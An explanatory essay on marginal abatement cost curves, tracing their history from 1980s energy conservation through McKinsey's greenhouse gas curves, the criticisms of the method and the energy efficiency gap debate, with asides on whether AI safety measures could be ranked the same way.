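# Marginal abatement cost curves and the ranking of AI safety measures

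## What an abatement cost curve shows

A marginal abatement cost curve is a chart that ranks ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by their cost per tonne. Governments, companies and international bodies use it to decide which cuts to make first and to estimate how much a budget can cut. "Abatement" means emissions avoided, and "marginal" refers to the cost of cutting one more tonne once all the cheaper cuts are in place. Energy analysts devised the method around 1980 for saving electricity and gas. Others applied it to greenhouse gases about ten years later, and the consultancy McKinsey made it famous with a global curve in 2007. Economists have disputed both the numbers and the logic.

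The same problem arises wherever people have more things to spend money on than they can pay for, including ways to reduce the risk of harm from artificial intelligence. A safety measure is any action intended to reduce that risk, such as an audit, a training method, a rule or a research grant, and nobody can pay for all of them. Whether anyone could rank these measures by cost, as climate analysts rank light bulbs and wind farms, depends first on what the climate chart requires.

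### Reading the bars

Each bar on the chart is one measure. Its width is the abatement potential, the tonnes of emissions the measure could avoid by a given date, and its height is the cost per tonne. The bars run from the lowest cost per tonne on the left to the highest on the right. A bar's area is the measure's total cost.

"Avoided" needs a comparison. Analysts measure every tonne against a baseline, also called business as usual: what they expect to happen if nobody takes any further measures. The cost is a difference too. Stéphane Hallegatte, a climate adviser at the World Bank, gives the case of a household that replaces a gas boiler with a heat pump. It pays for the installation and for electricity, and it stops paying for gas. The formula is

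abatement cost = (extra annual cost − annual savings) ÷ tonnes avoided per year

where the extra annual cost includes the purchase price, spread over the years the equipment lasts. The Clean Air Task Force's *Understanding a Marginal Abatement Cost Curve* (2026), a guide to curves for methane, has a version that covers the whole life of a measure at once: add up its costs and revenues, discount the later ones, and divide by the tonnes. If the savings exceed the cost, the result is below zero and the bar hangs beneath the axis. Analysts call this a negative-cost measure, one that is supposed to pay for itself.

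Three invented measures show how the ranking works.

| Measure | Extra cost per year | Savings per year | Tonnes avoided per year | Cost per tonne | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €10 | €40 of electricity | 0.2 | −€150 | 0.2 t |
| B | €100 | none | 5 | €20 | 5.2 t |
| C | €300 | none | 6 | €50 | 11.2 t |

If the target is 5 tonnes a year, the cheapest plan starts at the left of the curve with 0.2 tonnes from A and gets the other 4.8 from B, so C is not needed. The total cost is €96 for B less the €30 that A earns, which is €66, or about €13 a tonne on average. The last tonne costs €20, and economists focus on this figure because it is the price at which the target is just met. An emissions tax between €20 and €50 a tonne would lead a cost-conscious firm to choose the same measures, because A and B cost less than paying the tax and C costs more. The curve can therefore be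 used both to choose measures and to predict how people will respond to a price.

The arithmetic assumed that one can buy 96% of B. If B is all or nothing, the target of 5 tonnes still causes no trouble, because A and B together avoid 5.2 tonnes for €70. But if the target is 5.5 tonnes, a planner working from the left takes A, B and the whole of C for €370, although A and C alone would avoid 6.2 tonnes for €270. Choosing the cheapest measures per tonne first is safe when each measure is small relative to the target, but unreliable when the list consists of a few large, indivisible ones.

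### From saved kilowatt-hours to avoided tonnes

The oil shocks of the 1970s led American energy planners to ask whether it was cheaper to build a power station or to save the electricity it would have produced. Alan Meier and Arthur Rosenfeld recall in *Conservation Supply Curves* that several people, including Amory Lovins and John Sawhill, reached the general approach independently in the late 1970s. Meier, Rosenfeld and Janice Wright then turned it into a procedure. In *Supply curves of conserved energy for California's residential sector* (1982), they estimated that California's homes could save roughly 34% of their natural gas and 25% of their electricity for less than the marginal cost of that energy.

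Meier (1982), in *The Cost of Conserved Energy as an Investment Statistic*, set out the calculation for business readers. Extra insulation round a refrigeration unit costs $3,000 and saves 7,500 kilowatt-hours a year for ten years. Simple division gives 4 cents per kilowatt-hour saved. But the firm pays now and saves later, so Meier spreads the investment over the ten years as if the firm were repaying a loan:

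cost of conserved energy = (I ÷ E) × d ÷ (1 − (1 + d)^−n)

Here I is the investment, E the energy saved per year, n the number of years and d the discount rate, which is the annual return the firm expects from its money. At a discount rate of 15%, the cost doubles to 8 cents, still below the roughly 10 cents that New York's utility charged. At 5% it would be about 5 cents. The choice of discount rate changes the height of every bar that involves an investment.

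Unlike today's bars, Meier's left the value of the saved energy out of their height. He drew the energy price as a horizontal line across the chart instead, and everything below the line was worth doing. He considered this an advantage because a restaurant chain could calculate once that a better refrigerator motor saves electricity at 7.8 cents per kilowatt-hour and send the figure to every branch. The motor would be worth installing in New York, where electricity cost over 10 cents, but not in Portland, where it cost under 5.

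With tonnes on the horizontal axis that separation goes. The saved electricity is no longer the thing being counted, so its value moves into the numerator as a saving, and the height of the bar now depends on energy prices. It can also fall below zero, which never happened in Meier's own analysis. Levihn, in *On the problem of optimizing through least cost per unit*, credits the transfer to Tim Jackson, who published four such curves for the United Kingdom in 1991. In the one that Levihn reproduces, fuel switching stands at the far left, followed by appliances and industrial plants that produce heat and power together, and measures worth 191 million tonnes lie below zero. (Levihn's own subject is a fault in how the method ranks those negative bars.)

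Grubb, Edmonds and colleagues (1993), in *The Costs of Limiting Fossil-Fuel CO2 Emissions*, list several technology cost curves from the same few years as Jackson's and compare two for the United States. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, estimated that the best available equipment could save at most 24% to 44% of US electricity supply. Lovins's Rocky Mountain Institute put the maximum far higher. Grubb and colleagues write that "cost curves are a way of presenting data, not of generating results".

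### Bars from lists, smooth lines from models

For all the curves so far, an engineer lists the options, estimates a cost and a quantity for each, and sorts them. Economists often draw a similar-looking curve using a different procedure. They run a computer model of the energy system or the whole economy once with no carbon price, then again at a series of rising prices, and record how far emissions fall each time. Xiong, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *emIAM v1.0*, did this with an energy model called GET under 22 different price paths. They then fitted a curve of the form f(x) = a·x^b + c·x^d to the results, where x is the percentage cut from the baseline and f(x) is the carbon price that produces it.

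A smooth curve of this kind accounts for how measures affect one another because the model calculates them all together, but it doesn't show each measure separately. To find out what nuclear power contributes, Xiong and colleagues had to exclude it from the model and compare the curves with and without it. A list does show each measure separately, but it ignores how they affect one another.

The two procedures can disagree even on whether cutting emissions costs anything. In the National Academies' *A Framework for Evaluating Mitigation Options*, part of a 1992 report by an American expert panel, the economic models needed a carbon tax to reduce emissions, which implies a positive cost, while the panel's own list for buildings included large savings at negative cost. Most such models assume that people already do whatever saves them money, so they cannot show savings at negative cost. Lists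 do not rely on this assumption, but they omit much of the trouble and expense of getting people to act. The panel judged the list better suited to its task of comparing specific options. The same reasoning applies to choosing between an audit and a research grant, where a smooth curve with no named measures would be of little help.

An abatement cost curve shows what is technically possible but doesn't predict what will be adopted. The National Research Council's *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011) describes a workshop at which Jayant Sathaye of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory said that about 45% of the savings on an efficiency curve would remain after counting all the obstacles to adoption.

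### What the ranking needs in order to be valid

Sorting the bars by height gives a good guide to spending only under conditions that the chart does not show. Three AI safety measures illustrate what those conditions would require outside climate policy: an external audit of a new model before its release, a training method that makes a model less likely to help someone build a weapon, and a three-year grant to a university group that studies how to detect deception by AI systems.

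The bars need a common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so an analyst can compare a boiler in Poland with a light bulb in Brazil. Other gases have to be converted. Xiong and colleagues count a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a tonne of nitrous oxide as 265, using a convention that compares warming over a hundred years. Even a good unit leaves things out, and Kesicki and Ekins (2012), in *Marginal abatement cost curves*, object that the charts omit the side benefits of cutting emissions. The three AI measures have different outputs. An audit produces a list of faults, the training method produces a lower rate of dangerous answers on some test, and the grant may produce papers. Ranking them would require a shared unit, perhaps the probability of some specified harm, and a credible way to estimate how much each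 measure changes it.

A cost curve also depends on its baseline, which is what would happen without the measures. In the curves that the European Commission had drawn up for its member states, the technologies could hold emissions at their 1988 level for little or nothing in northern Europe but only at much greater cost in the south, largely because southern emissions were expected to grow faster anyway. Meier warned that anyone who overstates the original consumption will count savings of energy that nobody would have used. Suppose a developer would have adopted the training method anyway, because customers dislike models that cause scandals. Paying for it then avoids no risk, so its bar has no width. A similar doubt applies to the audit if the developer's own staff would have run the same tests, and to the grant if another funder was ready to step in. Informed people also differ enormously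 on the larger baseline behind these cases, which is how dangerous AI will be if nobody does anything more.

The measures should also be independent of one another. Mark Jaccard of Simon Fraser University told the National Research Council's workshop that a cost curve implies that fitting efficient light bulbs has nothing to do with improving the walls and roof. Hallegatte's heat pump is a stronger example, since the emissions it avoids depend on how clean the electricity is, and the cost of cleaning up the electricity depends on how many heat pumps there are. In its training slides, the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC) cautions against adding up the potentials of measures assessed one at a time.

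Meier's partial remedy was to estimate each measure as if every measure to its left were already in place. A measure taken out of order will then probably save more than the chart shows, so the error is on the cautious side. This works when measures overlap, as two ways of saving the same electricity do, but it fails when they depend on each other. An audit that finds a fault lowers the risk only if the developer can repair it, perhaps with the training method, and next year's auditors may use a test that the university group invents. Taken out of order, such measures would achieve less than their bars indicate.

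The curve also relies on costs staying constant, and they change for at least three reasons. They change with quantity, although the bar's flat top implies that the last fifth of the houses are as cheap to insulate as the first. They change over time. Hallegatte points to solar and wind power, which were expensive per tonne in 2007 and became cheap because governments had subsidised them when the curves gave reason not to. Costs also change with other prices. If cheaper electricity cut measure A's saving from €40 a year to €5, its cost would go from −€150 to €25 a tonne and it would drop behind B. In AI safety, the first few audits might go to experienced specialists and the fiftieth to people who have yet to learn the work. A training method that uses a fixed share of a developer's computing power costs more with each larger model, unless engineers find a cheaper way to do it.

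Finally, the planner must be free to take the measures in any order. Working from left to right assumes that an expensive measure can wait until the cheap ones are finished and then start at full speed. Hallegatte's counterexample is building renovation, which costs a lot per tonne and takes decades, so a country that leaves it until last will run out of builders and time. The audit of a new model has to happen before release, since an audit after release would be a different measure. The grant produces useful findings, if any, only after three years, too late to affect the several generations of models that developers will have released by then.

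## Engineering estimates: the McKinsey curves and the claim of free abatement

Three consultants in McKinsey's Stockholm office drew the curve that made marginal abatement cost curves famous. In *A cost curve for greenhouse gas reduction*, Enkvist, Nauclér and Rosander (2007) estimated that measures costing no more than €40 a tonne could cut the world's emissions in 2030 by 26.7 gigatonnes (billion tonnes), nearly half of what they expected the world to emit that year. They also estimated that almost a quarter of the cut would cost nothing, because energy savings would pay for it. Economists and engineers have argued about that claim ever since.

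### Making the 2007 curve

McKinsey began the study in spring 2006 with Vattenfall, a Swedish electricity company. Five professors from Imperial College London, the Stockholm School of Economics and Princeton reviewed the results. The team took its baseline from projections by the International Energy Agency and the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which emissions rise from 40 gigatonnes in 2002 to 58 in 2030. It then estimated the cost of the available measures in 2010, 2020 and 2030 for six regions (North America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe with Russia, other developed countries, China, and other developing countries). It concentrated on measures it expected to cost €40 a tonne or less in 2030.

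| Sector | Potential in 2030 at up to €40 a tonne (gigatonnes a year) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Forestry | 6.7 | Less deforestation, new planting |
| Manufacturing | 6.0 | Energy efficiency, carbon capture |
| Power | 5.9 | Wind, nuclear, carbon capture |
| Buildings | 3.7 | Insulation, lighting, appliances |
| Transport | 2.9 | Fuel-efficient vehicles, biofuels |
| Agriculture and waste | 1.5 | Farming without ploughing, methane from landfills |
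| Total | 26.7 | |

Power stations and factories, which had dominated the political debate, accounted for less than half of the total potential abatement. More than half of it was in developing countries, partly because building a clean factory is cheaper than rebuilding a dirty one. About 70% did not depend on any major technical advance.

The consultants took no position on how far the world should cut emissions, but used three targets then under discussion as illustrations. Holding atmospheric greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million would take 18 gigatonnes of abatement in 2030, a limit of 450 would take 26, and a limit of 400 would take 33. The last tonne would cost about €25, €40 and €50 respectively. The consultants based their cost estimates on the middle target.

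The free abatement came to about 6 gigatonnes, mostly in buildings and transport. Better insulation in a new house, for example, would cost less than the heating it saved over the years. Enkvist and colleagues estimated that such measures could nearly halve the growth of world electricity demand, from 2.5% to 1.3% a year, without making anyone less comfortable. They attributed the failure to adopt these measures to market imperfections, which policymakers would have to correct by aligning the incentives of companies and consumers.

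Capturing all the abatement potential below €40 a tonne would cost the world around €500 billion a year in 2030, or 0.6% of that year's projected GDP. If more expensive measures were needed, the cost could reach €1,100 billion, or 1.4%. Divided by 26.7 gigatonnes, these totals are about €19 and €41 a tonne, so the higher total is roughly what abatement would cost if the average tonne were as expensive as the most expensive tonne on the curve.

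Enkvist and colleagues called their own assumptions "clearly debatable", and some were bold. In estimating wind power's share, they assumed that every region would have begun cutting emissions by 2008. They attributed 3.1 gigatonnes of abatement in the power sector to carbon capture, which strips carbon dioxide from exhaust gases and stores it underground. This assumed that its cost would fall to €20–30 a tonne and that 85% of the coal-fired stations built after 2020 would have it. They asked readers to treat the volumes as potential abatement, not forecasts, and added in a footnote that the costs excluded any system needed to carry out the measures.

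The footnote matters most at the cheap end of the curve, where the missing cost is likely to be largest. A government can reach the power industry through a limited number of large, already regulated companies. But the potential for abatement in buildings and transport is spread over what the consultants described as billions of small emitters, often consumers, whom somebody has to inform, inspect, persuade or subsidise.

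### What a negative-cost measure leaves out

McKinsey followed in December 2007 with a study of the United States, *Reducing U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Creyts, Derkach and colleagues, 2007). It had an unusual mix of sponsors, including Shell, Honeywell, three energy utilities and two environmental groups, Environmental Defense and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Alan Meier, who had worked out the cost of conserved energy 25 years earlier, sat on the academic review panel. The team estimated the cost of more than 250 options and interviewed over 100 outside experts.

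The government projected that US emissions would grow from 7.2 gigatonnes in 2005 to 9.7 in 2030. McKinsey drew a curve for each of three levels of national effort and estimated abatement of 1.3, 3.0 and 4.5 gigatonnes at less than $50 a tonne. Bills then before Congress implied cuts of 3.5 to 5.2 gigatonnes, so only the highest level of effort would have met even the weaker bills. Almost 40% of the abatement had a negative cost.

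Creyts and colleagues explained what a negative cost meant more explicitly than the global article did. They spread each investment over the life of the equipment at a real discount rate of 7%. They counted capital, operating and maintenance costs minus energy savings, and left out transaction costs, the cost of finding information, taxes and subsidies. They also assumed that the new equipment served people as well as the old. They named the obstacles to adoption: the builder pays for the insulation while the buyer gets the lower bills, people don't know what their choices cost, and consumers typically want their money back in two to three years.

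A hypothetical appliance shows how much the estimate depends on these choices. It costs €100 more than the ordinary model, lasts ten years, saves €20 of electricity a year and avoids 0.1 tonnes of emissions a year. Choosing it takes an afternoon, which the buyer values at €50.

| Discount rate | Cost per tonne, appliance only | Cost per tonne, with the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, the rate McKinsey used for its 2010 global curve | −€77 | −€15 |
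| 7%, the rate in the US study | −€58 | €14 |
| 31%, for a buyer who wants the money back in three years | €132 | €298 |

Every row of the table describes the same appliance. At a 7% discount rate, it pays for itself unless the buyer's lost afternoon is counted. At 31%, the buyer turns it down either way, and the table doesn't show whether that is a mistake. If the 31% rate reflects ignorance or a landlord who doesn't pay the electricity bill, a government could improve matters with a standard or a label. If it reflects expensive credit or a reasonable suspicion that the appliance will break, much of the abatement that the curves show as free is not free. Field experiments on home insulation have since tested which explanation fits better.

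The Conference Board, a business research organisation that co-published the study, wrote in an opening letter that it had reviewed the method and thought it a useful starting point. But it warned that different assumptions, and a method that let consumers and technology respond, would probably change the results substantially. It singled out the projections of growth and technological change, the sensitivity of energy demand to prices, how quickly consumers would adopt the options, and interactions among them.

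### The same curve three years later

McKinsey redrew the global curve twice. Version 2 appeared in January 2009 in *Pathways to a low-carbon economy*, with support from ten organisations that included Vattenfall, Shell, Volvo and WWF. It covered more than 200 measures in ten sectors and 21 regions. *Impact of the financial crisis on carbon economics* (Enkvist, Dinkel and Lin, 2010) updated the curve to version 2.1.

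| | 2007 | Version 2 (2009) | Version 2.1 (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline emissions in 2030 (gigatonnes) | 58 | 70 | 66 |
| Highest cost included (€ a tonne) | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Abatement potential (gigatonnes) | 26.7 | about 38 | 38 |
| Share at zero or negative cost | nearly 25% | 29% | 35% |
| Average cost (€ a tonne) | about 19 | 4 | −6 |

The 2007 average is the €500 billion divided by the potential, and the limits and baselines differ, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Even so, the estimates changed considerably. The baseline alone grew by about 12 gigatonnes between 2007 and 2009, twice the abatement that the first curve showed as free.

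The step from version 2 to version 2.1 is more instructive because Enkvist, Dinkel and Lin left the technology projections alone. They adopted newer forecasts from the International Energy Agency and made a few improvements to the model. The agency now expected slower growth, which lowered the baseline by 6%. It also expected oil to cost $109 a barrel in 2030, up from $62 in its earlier forecast, both in 2006 prices. Higher fuel prices make saving fuel more valuable, so the estimated costs of insulation and efficient cars fell further below zero. Across 38 gigatonnes, the change in average cost turns a net cost of about €150 billion a year into a net saving of nearly €230 billion, mostly because the agency revised its oil forecast.

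The same forecast raised the estimated cost of other measures, including carbon capture, which uses a lot of energy. In 2007 the consultants had expected it to cost €20–30 a tonne. The team lifted the cost limit from €60 to €80 a tonne to keep the known forms of carbon capture on the chart. At the old limit, the abatement potential would have been about 36.5 gigatonnes.

The programme would need about €860 billion of extra investment a year by 2030, even though its average cost was below zero. Lenders would have to wait to recover that money. Enkvist, Dinkel and Lin listed three things their figures excluded: the higher return that a private investor would demand, the transaction and programme costs of large-scale action, and the effect of the measures on energy prices. Price changes could reduce the savings from the profitable measures, since oil would probably become cheaper if the world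 burned much less of it.

### How others read the curves

When version 2 appeared, Columbia University's blog post *McKinsey's new GHG abatement curve* (2009) remarked on the "ubiquity" of the first curve. The post described the new report as a detailed how-to guide to building a low-carbon economy, although McKinsey had offered potentials and left out the cost of implementing them. *We're from Wall Street and we're here to help*, in the American environmental magazine Grist, went further and said the curve had shown that the measures needed to stay at 450 parts per million had a net cost near zero. The 2007 article had put that cost at around €500 billion a year, which is small relative to the world economy but not negligible.

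Environmental Defense, one of the sponsors of the US study, took the results to Congress. Its press release, *Groundbreaking Analysis Finds Abundant, Low-Cost U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reduction Opportunities*, urged legislators to help companies pick the low-hanging fruit and reported that nearly 40% of the 250 options would more than pay for themselves. The study's figure was a share of the tonnes abated, and the share of options with a negative cost could be quite different. The error is minor, but it is easy to make when reading a chart that shows each measure as a bar and tonnes along an axis.

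Public bodies mostly used the curves for planning. The British Energy Research Partnership's *Scenario analysis* (2015) suggested using the McKinsey approach to set priorities for research and for deploying technologies. The World Bank drew a curve for Brazil. When Britain was preparing to replace the European emissions trading system with its own carbon pricing, the UK Government (2020) invited bids to supply abatement cost curves and the baselines they were built to match. The curves are best suited to planning a carbon price, since the price acts on them much as the tax did in the three-measure example.

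Companies had a similar interest. Half of the firms in Europe's energy-intensive industries had told McKinsey that the trading system was among the main influences on their long-term investments, and its carbon price had ranged from €6 to €31 a tonne since 2005. A power company could see from the 2007 curve that a price of €31 would cover the abatement cost of nuclear power, at up to €5 a tonne, and of typical wind power, at about €20. Carbon capture would roughly break even at that price if its cost fell as far as McKinsey hoped.

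### Objections to the method

At a workshop that the National Research Council summarised in 2011, Mark Jaccard said that leading energy modellers had moved away from such curves because they thought them misleading about costs and unhelpful for policy. He thought their view was too strong, but he worried that if large cuts look very cheap, ministers may conclude that they can do without compulsory measures such as emissions pricing and regulation. McKinsey had drawn the opposite conclusion from its own curves and called for standards and strong incentives, and Environmental Defense had used them to demand legislation. But Jaccard's worry is about what hurried readers conclude, and Grist's summary supports him on that point.

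Jaccard also objected that the curves treat a new technology as a perfect substitute for the old one, with the same quality of service and risk. The US study did assume that people would be equally well served. Jaccard preferred models that simulate how households and firms actually choose, though he admitted that their parameters were highly uncertain.

Jayant Sathaye estimated that about 45% of the savings on an efficiency curve remain once all the obstacles are counted. Applied to McKinsey's 6 gigatonnes of free abatement, that share would leave 2.7 gigatonnes, but this is only an illustration, since Sathaye was speaking of efficiency curves in general. He also pointed out that the curves can overstate costs. Efficient equipment in a steelworks may cut waste and maintenance as well as fuel, and counting those gains can both lower the measures' cost and change their order. Efficient furnaces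 and air conditioners had also become cheaper over the years.

Rich Richels of the Electric Power Research Institute had seen the same kind of free bars in studies from the late 1980s and thought they still hid costs. He wanted the debate to move from whether abatement was free to whether it was worth paying for. Ed Ryder of Dow Chemical explained that a well-run company may pass over a profitable efficiency project because its capital is limited and a new product line or a plant in another country may earn more. On his account, a company can be right to reject a project even when the curve correctly shows it as profitable.

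Marilyn Brown of the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed that each bar represent a policy, such as a building code, together with the technologies people would adopt in response to it, and she drew a curve of this kind for the southern United States. The height of a bar could then include the cost of running the policy, which fills the gap left by McKinsey's footnote. A curve for AI safety measures would need bars of this kind. An audit requirement needs a regulator that can enforce it and a developer that has to give outsiders access to its systems, so the auditor's fee might be the smallest part of the cost.

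Kesicki and Ekins also object that the curves treat uncertainty only in a limited way, that their assumptions are not transparent enough, and that they leave out how costs and options at one date depend on earlier actions. They add that analysts who assess measures one at a time may use inconsistent baselines, count the same tonne twice and ignore non-financial costs. The McKinsey work supports much of this criticism. The US study's three curves mainly represent different levels of national effort, though they look like a range of uncertainty. The 2007 article gives wind power an average cost of about €20 and mentions a wide range around it, but omits the inputs a reader would need to check either. The US team handled double counting better, removing overlaps when it combined the options.

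Kesicki and Ekins single out forestry as especially hard to fit into a cost curve. It was the largest sector in the 2007 study, with a quarter of the total potential. Nearly 3 gigatonnes of forestry's share came from halving deforestation in Africa and cutting it by three-quarters in Latin America. The study's price for these cuts reflected the low income from the farming that would otherwise replace the trees. An engineer can estimate the payments for lost harvests, but a government would also have to establish who owns the land and keep loggers from moving to other forests, and the curve leaves out both expenses.

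Hallegatte's complaint that the curves of 2007 discouraged solar and wind power also appears in *Proper use of the abatement cost to steer the transition*, from the French climate economics institute I4CE. The complaint is unfair to McKinsey's curve on wind, which had an abatement cost of half the curve's limit. It is fairer on solar panels, which Enkvist and colleagues listed among the technologies that still needed development or much lower costs. They asked regulators to support key technologies until their costs fell, but this advice was in the text, and the chart gave no reason to follow it.

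### The case for keeping the curves

Strachan and Kesicki (2011), in *Marginal abatement cost (MAC) curves*, found that simplistic use of the curves had misled policymakers and could bias their decisions, but still recommended keeping them as one guide among several. They envisioned a government redrawing its curve as it acted and learned more about costs. To improve the curves, they proposed modelling measures together, counting side benefits, representing uncertainty better and tracking cumulative emissions over time.

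Supporters often defend the curves as a way of organising an argument. *Marginal abatement cost curves for agricultural climate policy*, a review in the *Journal of Cleaner Production*, concludes that exact prediction is not necessarily their main purpose. On this view, the curves give people a common basis for a complicated discussion and show the cheap opportunities on one page. McKinsey's consultants made a similar claim in 2007, writing that they were no better than others at guessing future costs and that the value of their work lay in applying one method to every sector.

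This is a reasonable defence, but it requires the errors to be similar across measures. If every bar were 30% too low, the order would stay the same and the comparison would still be useful. But the costs McKinsey left out vary between measures. A nuclear power station requires a few very large decisions, while efficient lighting requires hundreds of millions of small ones, and including the cost of securing those decisions could change the order of the two. The defence works better for the chart's effect on discussion than for its ranking, because showing forests, which few people were talking about, beside power stations can redirect attention even if the exact order is wrong.

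Analysts still draw the curves but have changed the method. PE Media Network describes a later report for the Environmental Defense Fund that estimates the cost of each measure within the wider energy system, whereas traditional curves assume that one measure is used up before the next begins. *Constructing Carbon Abatement Cost Curves* (Glenk and colleagues, 2025) develops the curves for heavy industry.

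The most ambitious attempt to add side benefits used McKinsey's own numbers. The firm had planned a version 3 for 2011, and in January 2015 the curve was still listed as forthcoming when New Climate Economy's *Quantifying the multiple benefits from low-carbon actions* (2015) drew on it. New Climate Economy, the research project behind an international commission on growth and climate, turned the chart upside down so that benefits stood above the axis. It then added a sum per tonne to the measures concerned:

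- $100 for cuts in emissions from coal in rich countries and $50 in developing countries, for the illness and deaths that cleaner air prevents
- $60 for moving people from cars to buses and metros, for less congestion, fewer accidents and cleaner air
- $10 for protecting forests and restoring degraded land, for the gain to rural incomes
- $5 for energy efficiency in regions that import energy, for greater security of supply

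Several measures, including recycling, offshore wind and reduced deforestation, moved from a net cost to a net benefit. For some efficiency measures, especially those that replace a lot of coal, the total benefit tripled.

The additions are as large as the costs they correct. With them included, a measure that replaces coal at $60 a tonne has a net benefit of $40 a tonne in Germany and a net cost of $10 in India, though the engineering might be identical. The values are also uncertain. For developed countries, one of the estimates that New Climate Economy consulted for the health benefit in 2030 ranged from $116 to $662 a tonne. New Climate Economy deliberately chose figures below most of the literature and described them as illustrative. The values are lower in poor countries partly because the estimates value a life by what people would pay to reduce the risk of death, and people with less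 money can pay less.

An analyst ranking AI safety measures would have to make similar choices. An audit for dangerous capabilities may also find security holes and ordinary faults that matter to customers, and the position of its bar would depend on whether the analyst counts those findings and what price she puts on them. New Climate Economy advised against using its chart to choose specific measures, because side benefits vary so much from place to place. It added that some of its figures were averages for a whole shift to lower emissions, so cutting one more tonne would not necessarily bring the same benefit.

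## Field experiments and outcomes set against the estimates

The bars below the axis represent measures estimated to save more money than they cost, so economists ask why people haven't already taken them. In a 2009 report on the United States, McKinsey estimated that investing $520 billion in efficiency by 2020 would save energy worth more than $1.2 trillion, before counting the cost of running the programmes. Thirty years earlier, Daniel Yergin and the Harvard Business School's Energy Project had made much the same case, writing that Americans might use 30% to 40% less energy and live as well as before. Economists use the term "energy efficiency gap" for the difference between the efficiency investments that look profitable on paper and the ones people make.

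In *Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?*, Allcott and Greenstone (2012) reviewed the evidence and concluded that people overlook far fewer money-saving efficiency investments than McKinsey's figures imply. The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE), a Washington group that argues for efficiency policies, published a rebuttal within months. Both sides relied mostly on old or indirect evidence. Two large field experiments have since provided better evidence.

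### Why a buyer might refuse

Allcott and Greenstone describe the choice between an ordinary appliance and an efficient one with a single inequality. In simplified form, the buyer picks the efficient one if

γ × S − ξ > c

Here c is the extra purchase price. S is the value today of the energy the appliance will save, which depends on the energy price, how much the buyer uses the appliance, how much less energy it needs and the discount rate. ξ (xi) stands for costs the analyst can't see, such as the trouble of installing the appliance, and is negative if the unseen effects are welcome. γ (gamma) is the weight the buyer gives to future savings. A buyer with a γ of 1 counts them in full, and one with a γ of 0.6 acts as if each euro saved were worth 60 cents. Allcott and Greenstone use "efficiency gap" more narrowly than most people do. For them a gap exists only if γ is below 1, because otherwise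 buyers aren't making a mistake.

The hypothetical appliance costs €100 extra, and at a 7% discount rate its savings are worth about €140 today, so it looks worth buying. A buyer might still refuse it for one of three reasons. Choosing it may take an afternoon that the buyer values at €50, which reduces the benefit to €90. The buyer may count the savings at only 60% of their value, or €84. Or the engineers may have been wrong, and the appliance saves only half as much energy, worth €70. Sales figures would look the same in all three cases, but a government has no reason to intervene in the first, might offer a label or a subsidy in the second, and needs a better estimate in the third.

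Companies face many hidden costs in saving energy. The US Department of Energy gives small and medium-sized firms free energy audits, and Anderson and Newell (2004) studied how the firms responded. They turned down nearly half of the projects that would have paid back quickly, for reasons such as a shortage of staff, inconvenience to employees or a suspicion that the equipment would cause problems.

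Uncertainty can make it sensible to wait. A household can't get its money back on attic insulation, so if it insulates just before energy prices fall, it takes a loss. A household that waits a year gives up only one year's savings. Allcott and Greenstone leave the value of waiting out of their model, though they accept that it may matter in some settings.

A split incentive arises when a landlord pays for insulation and the tenant pays the heating bill. The landlord profits only if tenants will pay more rent for a well-insulated flat, and tenants can rarely see the insulation. Inattention is a simpler failure, in which buyers overlook running costs. Someone buying a printer may look at its price and forget the ink, which costs more over the years, and someone buying a fridge may forget the electricity.

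The remaining explanation is that the projected savings don't exist. Engineers had known since the 1980s that their estimates of savings from home insulation could be far above the savings later seen in households' bills, but Allcott and Greenstone reported that some simulation programs still weren't calibrated to real results.

### The dispute over the size of the gap

The US federal government has long paid to insulate and draught-proof the homes of poor families, and dozens of evaluations have compared their gas bills before and after. Martin Schweitzer's 2005 review of 38 of these evaluations put the average cost at $2,600 and the saving at about $260 a year. Allcott and Greenstone pointed out that the investment only breaks even if the savings last ten years, but earns 5.6% a year if they last 15 years and 7.8% if they last 20. After taking into account the home visits, paperwork and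 follow-up appointments, they saw little sign that people were passing up a profitable investment.

In a reply for the ACEEE, *Comments on "Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?"*, Nadel and Langer (2012) objected that the ten-year life was Allcott and Greenstone's own assumption, since Schweitzer had used 20 years. Measurements in Seattle had found that homes kept 86% of their first-year savings in the sixth year, from which Nadel and Langer extrapolated that 59% would remain after 20 years. They also wanted the estimates to include the value of warmer, less draughty rooms. These are fair points, though Allcott and Greenstone had also reported the 20-year figure, a return of 7.8%. That return is respectable, but it isn't so high that only a mistake could explain why people decline it.

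The two sides also disagreed about the return on attic insulation. Metcalf and Hassett (1999) had estimated an average of about 10%. Allcott and Greenstone argued that the households that had already insulated were probably the ones with the most to gain, so the rest would earn less. Nadel and Langer called this conjecture and asked for data.

Discount rates were a bigger problem than lifetimes. Arimura and colleagues (2011) estimated that American electricity companies subsidising efficient equipment spent 5.0 cents per kilowatt-hour saved at a 5% discount rate and 6.1 cents at 7%. Allcott and Greenstone added 70% for customers' own spending, which raised the figures to 8.5 and 10.4 cents, and compared them with an average electricity price of 9.1 cents. By that comparison, the programmes roughly broke even.

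Nadel and Langer replied that Arimura and colleagues had also used a 3% rate, which gave a cost of 4.1 cents, and that electricity companies could borrow at about 2.1% after inflation at the time. They also thought it was wrong to add the customers' share of the cost, because a utility compares the programme with building a power station, and electricity from a new gas plant cost 6.9 to 9.7 cents.

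The reply is right about the utility's decision, but an abatement cost is meant to include everyone's spending, so a cost curve should count the customers' share. With that share included, the cost at the 3% rate is about 7 cents, well below the price of electricity. The programmes were therefore worthwhile at 3%, marginal at 5% and a small loss at 7%. They had also reduced national electricity demand by only 1% to 2%, whereas engineering studies claimed that 20% to 60% could be saved at a profit.

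Davis (2010) found that renters were 1 to 10 percentage points less likely than owners to have appliances with the government's Energy Star label. Allcott and Greenstone considered this difference small, but Nadel and Langer pointed out that only about a quarter of households had such appliances at all, so for dishwashers a 10-point difference was a shortfall of about 40%. In California, owner-occupied houses were 12% to 20% more likely to have insulation than rented ones. Allcott and Greenstone calculated from this that renters used 1% to 2% more energy than they would if their homes were insulated at the same rate as owners'. Nadel and Langer replied that California's building code requires insulation in both kinds of home, which would hide much of the problem.

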